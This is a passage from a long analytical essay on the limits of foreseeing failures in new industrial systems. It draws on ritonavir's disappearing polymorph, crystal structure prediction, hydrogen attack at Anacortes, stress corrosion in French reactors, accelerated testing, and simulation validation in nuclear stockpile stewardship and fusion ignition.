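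The low output is better evidence of physical problems, but calculation could have predicted most of them. An exceptionally able designer, human or artificial, would probably have specified thicker tubes, enlarged the nitrogen plant and allowed for wetter lignite. That designer could not have prevented bad welds without also controlling the welding.

Kemper gives more support to the claim that designers need a full-size plant to learn from. The damaged scrubbers and badly designed trays did not matter much until two large gasifiers ran together at high load, and the operators had very few hours to observe them doing so. Southern planned to fix the trays and the lining during a shutdown in October 2017, but it closed the gasifiers four months earlier, so nobody found out which fault would have appeared next.

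## Unforeseen solid forms: disappearing polymorphs in drug manufacturing

Kemper's gasifiers ran for less than a year, so some of the plant's faults probably never had time to appear. But even a factory that has run well for years can begin to make something different with the same equipment and almost the same recipe. This happened in early 1998 to Abbott Laboratories, the American maker of the HIV drug ritonavir, when the drug's molecules packed into a crystal that nobody had seen before.

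Polymorphs are crystals of the same compound whose molecules are packed differently. Diamond and graphite, both pure carbon, are a familiar example. Polymorphs of a drug can differ in melting point, crystal shape and solubility (how much of the drug a given volume of liquid can dissolve). Solubility matters most to patients, because the body can absorb a drug only after it dissolves.

The more stable polymorph is always the less soluble one, because its molecules hold together more firmly. For dilute solutions the relationship is

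free-energy difference = *R* × *T* × ln(solubility of the less stable form ÷ solubility of the more stable form)

where *R* is the gas constant (0.0083 kilojoules per mole per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. Free energy is the quantity that is lowest in the most stable form. At 25 °C, a difference of 3 kilojoules per mole (kJ/mol) makes one form about 3.4 times as soluble as the other.

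### Why the stable form may come last

A less stable crystal can last indefinitely, as diamonds do, if there is no easy route to the stable form. Such a crystal is called metastable. Metastable forms often crystallize first, a pattern known as Ostwald's rule of stages.

The reason is nucleation, the step that starts a crystal. Dissolved molecules collide by chance and form small clusters. Most clusters fall apart because most of their molecules are on the surface, where they have too few neighbours to hold them. Only a cluster that happens to pass a critical size keeps growing. If the stable form has a higher barrier to nucleation than the metastable one, chemists may make the metastable form thousands of times before they see the stable one.

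If nuclei form at random at a steady rate *J* per litre per day, the chance of at least one in a volume *V* over a time *t* is 1 − e^(−*JVt*). Suppose the stable form nucleates once in 100,000 litre-days on average. A laboratory that runs 2,000 one-millilitre tests, each lasting a day, has a 1 in 50,000 chance of finding it. A factory that crystallizes 1,000 litres a day for 250 days has a 92 per cent chance. Real rates are less steady, since dust or an impurity can make nucleation far easier, but such accidents also have more opportunities to happen in a factory.

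After the first crystal forms, chance matters much less. A seed is a fragment of existing crystal that dissolved molecules can join without nucleation. Bučar, Lancaster and Bernstein (2015), in *Disappearing Polymorphs Revisited*, calculate that a speck too small to see could contain up to 10 billion seeds. A laboratory that has made the stable form may therefore get it every time, and the old form seems to disappear. The chemists Jack Dunitz and Joel Bernstein reviewed such cases in 1995 and argued that the old form can always be made again under the right conditions. Bučar and colleagues agree.

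Dunitz and Bernstein conceded that nobody had directly observed the stray seeds they blamed. The best evidence for such seeds comes from a patent trial over the ulcer drug ranitidine. Glaxo's pilot plant made one crystal form of ranitidine until 15 April 1980, when a second form appeared, and within a few batches the plant could no longer make the first. Other companies later followed Glaxo's original recipe and almost always got the second form, but they had started from commercial ranitidine, which was already the second form. In 1993 two chemists at Oxford instead synthesized ranitidine from scratch, followed the same recipe and got the first form three times.

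### Ritonavir

Abbott discovered ritonavir in late 1992. Its chemists looked for multiple crystal forms but found only one, now called Form I, and the company applied for approval with it in December 1995. The drug went on sale in 1996 as a liquid and as capsules filled with a nearly saturated solution of Form I. At the time, drug makers and regulators saw little reason to control the crystal form of a drug sold in solution, since the molecules are the same once dissolved.

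Abbott's own account is *Dealing with the Impact of Ritonavir Polymorphs on the Late Stages* (Chemburkar, Bauer and colleagues, 2000). Early in 1998, many lots of ritonavir capsules began to fail a dissolution test because much of the drug had come out of solution as a new crystal, Form II. In mixtures of alcohol and water at 5 °C, Form I was about four to six times as soluble as Form II. A solution nearly saturated with Form I therefore held several times more drug than could stay dissolved once Form II crystals were present.

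Abbott brought samples into its laboratories to study them, and within days every lot made there was Form II. Scientists who had been exposed to Form II then visited the company's factory in Italy, which had shown no detectable trace of it. Soon afterwards the factory began to produce significant amounts of Form II. Chemburkar and colleagues leave open whether this was a coincidence. Company officials quoted by Bučar and colleagues said that within five or six weeks Form II contaminated every place the product was. Abbott rebuilt facilities and looked for clean sites elsewhere before accepting that it could not get rid of the new form.

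Form II also disrupted the other manufacturing steps. About half of the factory lots that crystallized as Form II failed. Form II took up an impurity that stayed in the liquid when Form I crystallized, and it took longer to dry.

Abbott worked simultaneously on a new formulation that could cope with the lower solubility of Form II and on a way to make Form I again. In the laboratory, chemists stirred a few Form I seeds into heptane, a liquid in which ritonavir barely dissolves, and slowly dripped in a hot solution of the drug. The first drops met a large excess of seeds, and the crystals they formed became seeds for the next drops. This worked with seeds equal to 0.5 per cent of the drug, even in a contaminated laboratory and with pure Form II as the starting material. For the factory, Abbott developed a simpler method, in which operators boiled the solution long enough to dissolve all traces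 of Form II, added Form I seeds and cooled it slowly. The product contained less than 3 per cent Form II.

Regulators approved the reformulated drug in 1999. Bučar and colleagues report estimated revenue losses of more than $250 million and say the shortage left tens of thousands of AIDS patients without medication.

### Where Form II came from

Abbott found only one significant change in its manufacturing process, an extra wash with dilute potassium carbonate. Chemburkar and colleagues concluded that the wash could not be directly responsible, because at least 12 lots made after the change had gone into capsules without trouble. But 12 good lots are weak evidence against a small risk. If the wash had given each lot a 5 per cent chance of producing Form II, there would still have been a 54 per cent chance that all 12 were fine.

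Later research found that bases such as potassium carbonate break some ritonavir down into a compound shaped like the ritonavir molecule in Form II. This compound dissolves poorly and may have crystallized where some solvent had evaporated, and Form II may then have grown on it. This makes the wash a more likely cause than it first seemed, but doesn't prove it.

The shape of the molecule also explains why Form II was so slow to appear. One group of atoms in ritonavir has to twist into a higher-energy position before the molecule fits into Form II. In *Crystal size, shape, and conformational changes drive both the disappearance and reappearance*, Sacchi, Wright and colleagues (2024) estimate that this position is about 30 kJ/mol higher in energy and that the barrier to reaching it is about 90 kJ/mol. Few dissolved molecules are in the right shape at any moment, and a nucleus needs many of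 them together. The stronger bonds in the finished crystal more than offset the energy needed to twist the molecule.

This would have been hard to work out in 1996. Form I is denser than Form II, which is usually a sign of greater stability, and its molecules have the more common shape. But Form I makes poor use of some of the molecule's capacity for hydrogen bonds (attractions between a hydrogen atom on one molecule and an oxygen or nitrogen atom on another), and a later statistical study found its bonding pattern improbable.

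Chemburkar and colleagues argued in 2000 that Form II used its strong hydrogen bonds so fully that no equally insoluble form was likely to exist. So far they have been right, though chemists have since found other forms. A screen of about 2,000 crystallization experiments found three, two of which include water or solvent in the crystal. In 2022 two teams independently found another by cooling melted ritonavir (Parent, Smith and colleagues, 2023, *Ritonavir Form III*). A different team had made it in 2014 but mistaken it for Form IV. *Crystal Structure of Ritonavir Form IV and Thermodynamic Relationships between Ritonavir Polymorphs* (Parent, Smit and colleagues, 2026) reports that Form II is the most stable of the four known polymorphs.

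A quick experiment might have found Form II before the launch. Sacchi and colleagues ground Form I in a ball mill with a little isopropanol, and all of it turned into Form II within minutes. Grinding Form II with water for more than two hours turned it back into Form I, because Form I is the more stable form when the crystals are extremely small and needle-shaped. They had also made Form II during the work, so stray seed crystals may have sped up the first conversion, and Abbott would have had no such seeds.

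### Rotigotine

Ritonavir's Form II appeared about five years after the drug was discovered. Rotigotine, a drug for Parkinson's disease, had been known since the 1980s, but no second form was seen until 2008, when snowflake-like crystals of a new, more stable polymorph appeared in the skin patches that deliver it. The manufacturer, UCB, kept Europe supplied by refrigerating the patches, which slowed the crystals' growth. The patches became unavailable in the United States, where regulators did not approve a version that needed no refrigeration until 2012.

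### Crystal structure prediction

Crystal structure prediction is the use of a computer to find the crystals that a molecule could form, starting from its chemical formula and bonds. It has two stages:

1. Generation: the program bends the molecule into many shapes and packs them into repeating boxes of different sizes, angles and symmetries. This can give millions of candidate crystals.
2. Ranking: quick approximate formulas discard most of the candidates. Density functional theory (DFT), an approximate way of solving the quantum mechanics of electrons, then gives the lattice energy of the rest, which is the energy that holds the crystal together. Some groups also add the effect of the molecules' vibrations at room temperature.

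The candidate with the lowest energy is the predicted stable form, and others within a few kJ/mol are possible metastable ones.

The energy ranking has to be extremely accurate. *The seventh blind test of crystal structure prediction* (Hunnisett, Francia and colleagues, 2024) reports that polymorphs typically differ by 1 to 2 kJ/mol and almost always by less than 8, while good DFT methods have an error of about 3. Ritonavir's solubilities at 5 °C imply a difference of roughly 3 to 4 kJ/mol between Forms I and II. Sacchi and colleagues calculated lattice energies of −395 kJ/mol for Form I and −400 for Form II, correctly ranking Form II as more stable, but the difference is only about 1 per cent of the total. They also already knew both structures, while a designer in 1996 would have had to find Form II among all the other candidates.

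The Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre, which keeps the main database of such crystals, has tested these methods since 1999. The organizers give research groups a molecule whose crystal structures are unpublished and compare the predicted structures with the real ones. The largest molecule in the first test had 28 atoms, compared with 98 in ritonavir. The seventh and latest reported test ran from 2020 to 2022 and gave 28 groups seven much harder targets, including drug-like molecules.

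Hunnisett, Nyman and colleagues (2024) report that, in the generation stage, one group generated correct structures for all seven targets and a group from the company XtalPi did so for six. Most groups had limited success, and different methods still produced sets of candidates that overlapped very little. Together, the groups used more than 46 million processor-core hours. One crystal had such a complicated repeating unit that a standard search would have missed it, and groups had an X-ray pattern to guide them.

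In the ranking stage, groups received lists of 100 or 500 candidates. The results of three groups agreed very well with experiment for every target except a molecule with eight known polymorphs. Hunnisett and colleagues had little confidence that laboratory work had found all of that molecule's forms, so the disagreement could mean that the calculation was wrong or that chemists have not yet made the most stable crystal.

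If the calculations are right, that second situation is common. Neumann and van de Streek (2018), in *How many ritonavir cases are there still out there?*, analysed commercial predictions for 41 drug compounds and estimated that chemists have not yet observed the most stable form of 15 to 45 per cent of small-molecule drugs on the market. Neumann's company sells such predictions, and drug makers may commission them mainly for molecules that worry them, which would push the estimate up. Some of the predicted forms may also be products of the 3 kJ/mol error. But even 15 per cent is far higher than the share of marketed drugs that have had trouble like ritonavir's.

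Recent work has mainly reduced the computation needed for prediction. Machine-learned potentials are models trained on DFT results to estimate the energy of new arrangements of atoms. *Open Molecular Crystals 2025 (OMC25) Dataset and Models* (2025) describes them as reaching similar accuracy to DFT with a fraction of the computation, and *FastCSP* (2025) and *DFT Accuracy on Crystal Structure Prediction with Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) apply them to crystal structure prediction. Faster energy calculations allow a wider search, which should help find candidates that would otherwise be missed. The ranking is still no better than DFT's, because models trained on DFT results also reproduce its errors. *Riemannian Flow Models with Reinforcement Learning for Molecular Crystal Structure Prediction* (September 2026) still calls the prediction of molecular crystals "an outstanding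 challenge".

### Predicting when a form will appear

A perfect ranking would have shown that Form II could exist, but not that it would appear in 1998, because standard crystal structure prediction leaves out how fast crystals nucleate and grow. To estimate the timing, Abbott would have needed Form II's nucleation rate with the solvents and impurities in its own process. *Influence of Solvent Selection on the Crystallizability and Polymorphic Selectivity* notes that very little has been published on how ritonavir nucleates in different solvents. Small changes in temperature also matter. When Parent and colleagues held melted ritonavir at different temperatures for five hours, they got the most crystals at 80 °C, few at 70 or 90 °C, and none at 100 °C.

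Even if a designer knew the exact nucleation rate, they could not predict when the first nucleus would form. If the average wait is two years, there is a 4 per cent chance that it forms within a month and a 14 per cent chance that it takes more than four years. No designer, however intelligent, could remove that uncertainty by reasoning, because it comes from the random motion of molecules.

But a designer who knows that a more stable form exists may not need to know when it will appear. The company can make that form from the start and design the capsule around its solubility, as Abbott eventually did. *DFT Accuracy on Crystal Structure Prediction with Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* cites a 2025 case in which chemists found the most stable form of a drug molecule by screening candidates on a computer and then running targeted crystallizations. Most of the 20 largest pharmaceutical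 and agrochemical companies now routinely use crystal structure prediction alongside laboratory screening. Ritonavir is therefore good evidence that an unforeseen solid form could appear in a well-run factory in the 1990s, but weaker evidence that a much better designer would have to encounter the same problem at full scale.

Prediction also gives many false alarms, because it produces far more plausible crystals than chemists observe. The same is true of the inorganic materials that AI systems propose. A company that refused to sell any drug predicted to have a more stable form would give up many that would never have caused trouble. The stable form may also dissolve too poorly to work as a medicine, so the company would need to use the metastable form and keep the stable one out of the product.

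To check a prediction, chemists have to try to make the crystal. These experiments are small and cheap compared with a pilot plant, but a successful one introduces seed crystals of the stable form into the building, so a company that still wants to sell the metastable form would be wise to run them far from its factory.

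## Slow degradation: faults that need time to appear

The first crystal of ritonavir's Form II formed by chance, and the product showed no change until then. Other faults begin on a plant's first day and grow for months or decades before anyone notices them. Slow degradation is gradual physical or chemical damage that stops a part from doing its job only when it passes some threshold. A pipe with a crack halfway through its wall, for example, may still hold its pressure. The common kinds are:

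- corrosion, in which a metal reacts with its surroundings
- cracking under steady or repeated stress
- creep, the slow stretching of hot metal under load
- fouling, the build-up of deposits on surfaces such as heat-exchanger tubes
- catalyst poisoning, in which an impurity such as sulphur sticks to a catalyst and disables it
- wear

RAND measured output only in a plant's first year, and Kemper's gasifiers ran for less than a year, so neither gives much evidence about these faults.

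Testing many copies at once only partly makes up for a short test. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of a fuel pump that becomes more likely to fail as it ages. By the handbook's formula, 3 per cent of the pumps fail in their first year and 30 per cent within five years. At a constant failure rate, the five-year figure would be about 15 per cent. A one-year test of a very large number of pumps would show the rate starting to rise but would miss any fault that begins in the third year.

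### Accelerated testing

An accelerated test runs a product hotter, wetter, at higher voltage or more often than in normal use, so that it fails sooner. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of a satellite whose builders have eight months to test components that must last 10 to 15 years. Their tests have to age the components about 15 to 23 times faster than normal use would.

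The simplest method is to use the product more often. In one type of washing machine, half of the bearings fail within 12 years at eight loads a week, so half should fail within about 10 months at 112 loads a week. This doesn't help much with a process plant, which normally runs day and night already.

Engineers therefore often use heat, which speeds up most chemical reactions. The test is valid only if heat causes the same failures as normal use, just sooner. ASTM, a standards body, describes this assumption as crucial to the final estimate. If it holds, engineers can multiply the test time by a constant, the acceleration factor, to get the equivalent time in normal use. For a single reaction, the Arrhenius equation gives

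acceleration factor = exp[(*E* ÷ *k*) × (1 ÷ *T*(use) − 1 ÷ *T*(test))]

where *T* is the temperature in kelvin and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 0.00008617 electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. *E* is the activation energy, the energy barrier that molecules must cross to react, and it depends on the mechanism.

Suppose a part will operate at 25 °C (298 K) and engineers test it at 85 °C (358 K). The reciprocals of the two kelvin temperatures differ by 0.000562, and dividing that by *k* gives 6.52. With an activation energy of 0.7 eV, the acceleration factor is exp(4.56), or about 96. The table shows how much the factor changes with the activation energy, which according to NIST typically lies between 0.3 and 1.5 eV.

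| Activation energy | Acceleration factor | Time at 25 °C that 1,000 hours at 85 °C stands for |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 eV | 7 | 10 months |
| 0.5 eV | 26 | 3 years |
| 0.7 eV | 96 | 11 years |
| 1.0 eV | 680 | 77 years |
| 1.5 eV | 17,700 | 2,000 years |

Companies routinely rely on this arithmetic. In *Details of Reliability Calculations*, the chip maker Analog Devices treats 1,000 hours at 125 °C as equivalent to ten years at 55 °C, assuming an activation energy of 0.7 eV. The company's acceleration factor of 77 gives just under nine years. If the true activation energy were 0.5 eV, the test would represent about two and a half years.

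Engineers can estimate the activation energy by testing at several temperatures, but they need failures at each one. Escobar and Meeker describe an electronic device that was meant to work at 10 °C. In tests, 14 of 15 units failed at 80 °C, 9 of 20 at 60 °C, 10 of 100 at 40 °C and none of 30 at 10 °C. The engineers fitted a line through the hotter results and extended it to 10 °C, where they had no failures to check it against.

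### When heat changes the mechanism

A product can usually fail in several ways, and each has its own acceleration factor. If a part passes the 1,000-hour test at 85 °C, that is good evidence that a 0.7 eV mechanism will not destroy it within 11 years. But a 0.3 eV mechanism that destroys the part after five years of normal use would take about 6,200 hours at 85 °C, so the test would end too early to reveal it.

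The test can also reject a good part. One that fails through a 1.5 eV mechanism might have lasted 2,000 years at 25 °C. Escobar and Meeker cite a company that spent heavily to remove a fault that would never have occurred in normal use. They also describe a test of light-emitting diodes at six temperatures and two currents. At the highest setting, 130 °C and 40 milliamps, the diodes began to fail in a new way. Engineers who included those results got physically impossible estimates of the diodes' life in normal use.

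The reliability engineer R. A. Evans, whom Escobar and Meeker quote, considered acceleration factors of 10 reasonable and called much larger ones "figments of the imagination". That seems too strict for electronics, where firms have long experience with a few well-studied failure mechanisms. His warning applies better to a new process, because nobody yet knows all the ways it can fail.

### Hydrogen attack at Anacortes

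In 1910, hydrogen damage burst Bosch's steel tubes after 80 hours, but it took about 38 years to destroy a heat exchanger at Tesoro's refinery in Anacortes, Washington. The carbon-steel vessel ruptured on 2 April 2010 while workers were restarting a neighbouring set of exchangers after cleaning. Hot hydrogen and naphtha, a light oil, escaped and caught fire, killing seven workers.

The exchanger's designers had chosen the steel using the Nelson curves, a chart that the American Petroleum Institute (API) publishes for refiners. The engineer George Nelson drew the first version in 1949 from the industry's experience of damage. For each type of steel, a line separates the temperatures and hydrogen pressures at which attack has occurred from those that refiners can regard as safe. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Catastrophic Rupture of Heat Exchanger* (2014) estimates that the vessel broke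 at welds on the safe side of the line. The coldest damaged weld had run up to 67 °C below it.

That estimate comes from a computer simulation, because neither Tesoro nor the previous owner, Shell, had installed temperature sensors between the exchangers. The investigators also had to guess how fouling had spread through the tubes, so the 67 °C figure is uncertain. But they learned of at least eight other recent refinery cases of damage below the line. API's *Carbon Steel Degradation in High Temperature Hydrogen Service*, a 2011 alert, noted that all the newly reported cases involved steel that had not been heat-treated after welding to relieve stress.

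Tesoro never inspected the exchanger for hydrogen attack. The Board estimates that its hottest part, which had a protective stainless-steel lining, sometimes operated above the line, which required an inspection under the company's own rules. An inspection late in the exchanger's life might well have found the damage, since a twin exchanger that did not rupture had a crack more than halfway around one weld and more than a third of the way through the wall. Early damage is much harder to find because it is microscopic and confined to small areas, and the Board found that few inspectors have the skill to detect it.

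In 2016 API added a lower line for carbon steel without heat treatment, placing it below 13 newly reported failures. The Chemical Safety Board objected that the new line still allowed some of the conditions in which the Tesoro exchanger had cracked. API replied that designers normally leave a further margin of 28 °C. But the Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* points out that this margin applies only to new equipment, and old equipment is much more likely to fail.

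The chart's deeper weakness was that its lines did not specify a length of service. People drew the lines beneath reported failures, so conditions that destroy steel in 40 years looked safe until some steel had been in use that long. Sutton, in *Reassessing Equipment in High-Temperature Hydrogen Service Using the New Time-Dependent Nelson Curves*, explains that the 2016 lines correspond roughly to failure after 20 years, so older equipment may be in danger even below them. Sutton helped develop the new curves, and his employer sells assessments based on them. However, Becht, another engineering firm, reports excellent agreement between the existing lines and its own model at 200,000 hours, or about 23 years.

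Engineers had understood the mechanism for about a century, but they did not expect it at these temperatures until a fatal explosion showed they were wrong. A sceptical designer could have avoided the problem by paying for a steel with more chromium, which resists this attack much better.

### Stress corrosion in French reactors

Stress corrosion is cracking that occurs when a metal is under tension in a corrosive environment. In October 2021 the French utility EDF reported flaws in pipe welds at its Civaux 1 reactor, according to *Stress corrosion phenomenon detected on Civaux 1 and 2* (2022) by ASN, then France's nuclear safety regulator. The pipes belong to a system that injects cooling water into the reactor in an emergency. Ultrasonic checks during the reactor's second ten-yearly shutdown had found the flaws, and laboratory examination of pipe sections identified stress corrosion.

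EDF already knew of stress corrosion in other parts of its reactors but did not expect it in these pipes because, ASN explains, they are stainless steel, which engineers considered resistant. *Stress Corrosion Cracking in French Reactors* (Simon, 2024) describes the first discovery as accidental. Civaux 2 had last had such checks in 2012, according to ASN, so EDF shut it down early to inspect it and found similar flaws. EDF then found cracks at Chooz and Penly. By May 2022, 12 reactors were shut down for inspection, Nuclear Engineering International reported.

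EDF also judged which pipes were at risk by their shape, which proved unreliable. It later found a crack 23 millimetres deep in a wall 27 millimetres thick, extending about a quarter of the way round a pipe it had considered safe. Nuclear Engineering International reported that workers had repaired the weld twice during construction, which had probably changed the stresses in the metal. A designer could not have worked this out from the drawings, but someone with the construction records could have picked that weld for an early check.

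### Solar cells and batteries

Silicon heterojunction cells, a newer type of solar cell, have a very thin layer of amorphous (non-crystalline) silicon, in which hydrogen neutralizes defects that would otherwise waste energy. *Fermi Level and Light Driven Defect Generation in Silicon Solar Cells* (2025) describes an extra loss of 0.5 per cent a year in these cells, which researchers have linked to the loss of hydrogen. This adds up to about 12 per cent over 25 years, but dust and weather could easily hide the first year's loss in a one-year outdoor test.

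For about 50 years, researchers have studied how light degrades amorphous silicon. They know that heating it in the dark reverses the damage, but they still have no agreed theory of the cause. Interest revived when heterojunction cells began to lose voltage in a similar way. A designer who knew the older work would have had reason to suspect the problem but no reliable way to calculate its size.

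Some silicon cells also degrade when they are both warm and exposed to light. A standard test for this was published in 2022. *Production of Upgraded Metallurgical Grade (UMG) silicon* (2026) describes a treatment that manufacturers can apply beforehand to minimize the loss. It also reports treating cells that had degraded in light by keeping them at 140 °C under bright light for two hours.

Lithium-ion batteries can deteriorate much more abruptly. Some cells lose capacity slowly for most of their life and then rapidly, and the bend in the graph is called a knee. *"Knees" in lithium-ion battery aging trajectories* (Attia, Bills and colleagues, 2022) reviews the subject. If a cell loses 0.01 per cent of its original capacity in each charge-discharge cycle, an engineer who extrapolates from that rate will expect it to fall to 80 per cent after 2,000 cycles. But if the loss rises to 0.1 per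 cent a cycle after the 800th, the cell will reach 80 per cent after 920.

Loss of usable lithium and rising internal resistance are two well-understood causes of battery ageing. Researchers find it harder to predict when a particular cell will reach the knee, the point where its capacity starts to fall much faster. They find out by cycling cells until they fail, which is much cheaper than running a chemical plant to failure.

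### Ways to shorten the wait

In all four cases engineers knew of the mechanism or a closely related one. They lacked a reliable estimate of how fast it would act in the particular material and conditions. Reading more widely would have helped them list the possible faults, but estimating the rates takes measurements or a good model.

Better sensors can provide those measurements sooner. If damage grows steadily and reaches its threshold after 20 years, an instrument that can detect 1 per cent of that damage will reveal the rate in about ten weeks. *Multiwavelength Photoluminescence as a Non-destructive Probe of Depth-Dependent UV Damage* (October 2026) describes such a method for perovskite solar cells, a newer type with a different light-absorbing material. The experimenters shone light of different colours on cells exposed to ultraviolet light and measured the response. Without cutting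 the cells open, they traced most of the damage to one buried boundary between layers, and found that a chemical treatment there reduced it. The ten-week estimate fails for damage that starts slowly and then accelerates, as in a battery with a knee.

Mechanistic models calculate damage from its physical causes. Sutton's model adds the pressure of methane trapped in the steel to the other stresses stretching the metal. It can therefore estimate a time to failure, which the old chart could not. But engineers developed the time-based curves only after decades of failures had shown them what to study. They also had to merge the results of different models and cut off parts of the curves by hand. Nuclear weapons laboratories face a similar problem with plutonium, which ages over decades.

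A third approach is to predict a product's life from its early behaviour. *Continuous ageing trajectory representations for knee-aware lifetime prediction of lithium-ion batteries* (2026) tests this on batteries with different chemistries and patterns of use. It finds that the start of the knee is strongly related to the end of a cell's life, and that early-life data help predict it. Such methods learn from cells already run to failure, so they are least reliable for a new chemistry that fails in a new way.

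Overdesign avoids the need for an exact prediction. An engineer at Honeywell UOP, an engineering firm, explains in a discussion published by AFPM, an American refiners' association, that the firm chooses steel for a vessel's maximum design temperature and pressure, even if the vessel will normally run cooler. In 2012 the firm also began to require heat treatment for carbon steel used in conditions slightly below API's line, four years before API changed its chart. ASN likewise called the French cracks a reminder of the need for safety margins. Margins cost money, however, and they protect best against faults that the designer has thought of. The French pipes cracked even though their stainless steel was supposed to be resistant.

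Planned replacement works if engineers can set a lower limit on how long a part will last. For hydrogen attack, Sutton describes dividing the time the steel has spent in each set of conditions by the time it would survive in them, then adding the fractions. Ten years in conditions that would destroy the steel in 40 years use up a quarter of its life. Six more in conditions that would destroy it in ten use up another 60 per cent, bringing the total to 85 per cent, so the owner should plan a replacement soon.

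Slow faults rarely stop a new plant from starting up. The Anacortes exchanger worked for decades, and a builder in a hurry might accept parts that last only five years. The greater danger is copying a design before the first plant has aged. World Nuclear News' *Regulator approves EDF's plan for checking corrosion issues* reports that after the discovery at Civaux, EDF took all four reactors of that design out of service, including the two at Chooz. A company that built a hundred copies of a new plant within two years could find the same fault in all of them at about the same time.

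## Simulation and its validated domain: nuclear weapons and aircraft

A company that cannot wait twenty years to see how its first plant ages can try to simulate the aging. A simulation is a computer program that solves the equations for a physical system, usually by dividing the system into small cells and working forward in short time steps. Engineers need to check both the program and the equations before trusting the result.

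Verification means checking that the program solves its equations correctly. The US National Academies describe a method in which the engineer chooses the answer first. For a bar that conducts heat, the engineer might choose a temperature that varies along the bar as sin *x*, then work out the heat supply that would produce it. If the program receives that heat supply and returns anything other than sin *x*, it contains a mistake.

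Validation checks whether the equations and inputs are the right ones, which requires measurements of the real system. *Verification & Validation*, from the simulation software maker Ansys, sums up verification as "solving the equations right" and validation as "solving the right equations". A flawless stress calculation would not have saved Bosch's steel tubes, because it would have left out the hydrogen damage. Validation also depends on the model's purpose. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), in a definition that UCLouvain reproduces, judges accuracy "from the perspective of the intended uses of the model". A flow program that is accurate for a cruising airliner may therefore be inaccurate for one about to stall.

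A simulation's validated domain is the range of conditions in which engineers have checked it against measurements. Using the simulation between checked conditions is interpolation, and using it beyond them is extrapolation. If engineers have checked a reactor model at 10, 20 and 30 bar, a prediction for 25 bar is interpolation and one for 60 bar is extrapolation.

With several variables, the boundary of the validated domain is harder to see. Suppose engineers tested a reactor hot at low pressure and cool at high pressure. Running it hot at high pressure is extrapolation, even though they have tested each value separately. Conversely, a much larger plant can lie inside the domain if it shares the small one's dimensionless numbers. Interpolation can fail too, if something changes abruptly between the checked points. Somebody who had never heard of boiling would get a poor idea of what happens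 to water at 100 °C from measurements at 90 °C and 110 °C. The textbook chapter *Validation of Simulations* points out that engineers also need to know how good the predictions are away from the checked points, where they have no measurements.

### Nuclear weapons without test explosions

The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear test explosions between 1945 and September 1992, and none since. The programme that replaced testing, called stockpile stewardship, began in the mid-1990s. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, now runs it. Every year the directors of the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, assess each type of warhead and report whether they need a test explosion to settle any doubt, and they have never asked for one.

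The records of the old tests are the programme's most valuable asset because they mark out the validated domain. Older simulation codes had adjustable factors that designers tuned separately for each test, which made it easy to match a known result but hard to predict how an altered weapon would behave. The laboratories have since tried to replace these factors with better physics and to match many tests with the same settings. They also run new experiments on parts of the problem with powerful X-ray machines, lasers, and underground plutonium tests that stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction, but no experiment reproduces the whole explosion.

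The laboratories judge whether a weapon is sound by comparing margins with uncertainties. Suppose a component works if some quantity reaches at least 100, and the simulation gives 130. The margin is 30. If errors in the threshold and the prediction could together amount to 15, the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 2. If ageing lowers the expected value to 120, the ratio falls to about 1.3, and the laboratory has to restore the margin or reduce the uncertainty before the ratio reaches 1. The method's weakness is that the 15 includes only errors that physicists know how to estimate.

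The ageing of plutonium illustrates the difficulty. Most American pits, the plutonium cores of warheads, date from 1978 to 1989. Radioactive decay slowly damages the metal and leaves helium inside it. The laboratories sped up the damage by mixing in another form of plutonium that decays much faster. This accelerated test has the usual weakness, because metal that suffers decades of damage in a few years has less time to recover. In 2006 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, reviewed the evidence and judged that most types of pit would last more than 100 years. In 2019 JASON was more cautious, calling for more research on ageing and urging the government to resume making pits as soon as it could, so as not to depend on how long the old ones last.

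By 2026 the government was giving production more priority. The Department of Energy (2025) had requested funding to run seven warhead modernization programmes at once and to make at least 80 pits a year as close to 2030 as possible. Brandon Williams (2026), the head of NNSA, told Congress in April that the agency would "no longer be defined solely as a scientific stewardship organization". GAO, Congress's auditor, reports NNSA as saying that many of the science facilities that support the programme are decades old. In October 2025 President Trump called for nuclear testing to resume, but the budget request for fiscal 2027 had no line for it, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026).

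Stewardship is probably the best example of simulation replacing full-scale testing. But it started with a huge stock of full-scale test results, and the designers have kept new warheads close to designs they had already tested. In the terms used for plants, these are nth-of-a-kind weapons with modified parts. Nobody has exploded a refurbished warhead, so there is no direct evidence that the laboratories' confidence is justified.

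### Fusion ignition at Livermore

Livermore, one of the same laboratories, also used simulation to predict something nobody had done. The National Ignition Facility fires 192 laser beams into a small metal can, producing X-rays that crush a capsule about 2 millimetres wide containing two heavy forms of hydrogen. Ignition occurs when the fusion reactions heat the fuel enough to drive further reactions, and the usual benchmark is that the fuel releases more energy than the lasers delivered. Based on their simulations, the physicists planned to reach ignition by the end of September 2012. By that date, their best shots had released a few thousand joules of fusion energy from laser pulses of well over a million joules.

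The capsule has to keep its shape while its radius shrinks about thirtyfold, which makes small errors very large. A shell that starts at radius *R* travels 0.967*R* to reach *R*/30. If one side travels 1 per cent further than the other, the difference is 0.0097*R*, or 29 per cent of the final radius. Many physicists had blamed low yields mainly on fine ripples at the boundaries between layers. *Drive Asymmetry and the Origin of Turbulence in an ICF Implosion* (2012), which reports simulations from Los Alamos, found that slightly uneven pressure on the capsule could also push large fingers of cold fuel into the hot centre and stop ignition.

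The instruments did not always reveal such errors. *Numerical Modeling of the Sensitivity of X-Ray Driven Implosions* (2012) reports calculations in which one kind of distortion lowers the central pressure but appears in the X-ray images as a different kind. An experimenter who corrected the shape in the image could therefore have corrected the wrong distortion.

Capsule material also leaked into the fuel and cooled it, partly through the fine tube used to fill the capsule. *Cloud and Microjet Mix* (2022) quotes a review of the 2009–2012 campaign, which found that nearly identical shots gave very different yields and that three-dimensional simulations did not predict the spread. The review attributed most of the spread to varying amounts of this contamination.

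Over the next ten years the team changed the capsule, the can and the laser pulse. A shot in August 2021 released 1.3 million joules, and attempts to repeat it over the following months fell well short. On 5 December 2022 the lasers delivered 2.05 million joules and the fuel released 3.15 million.

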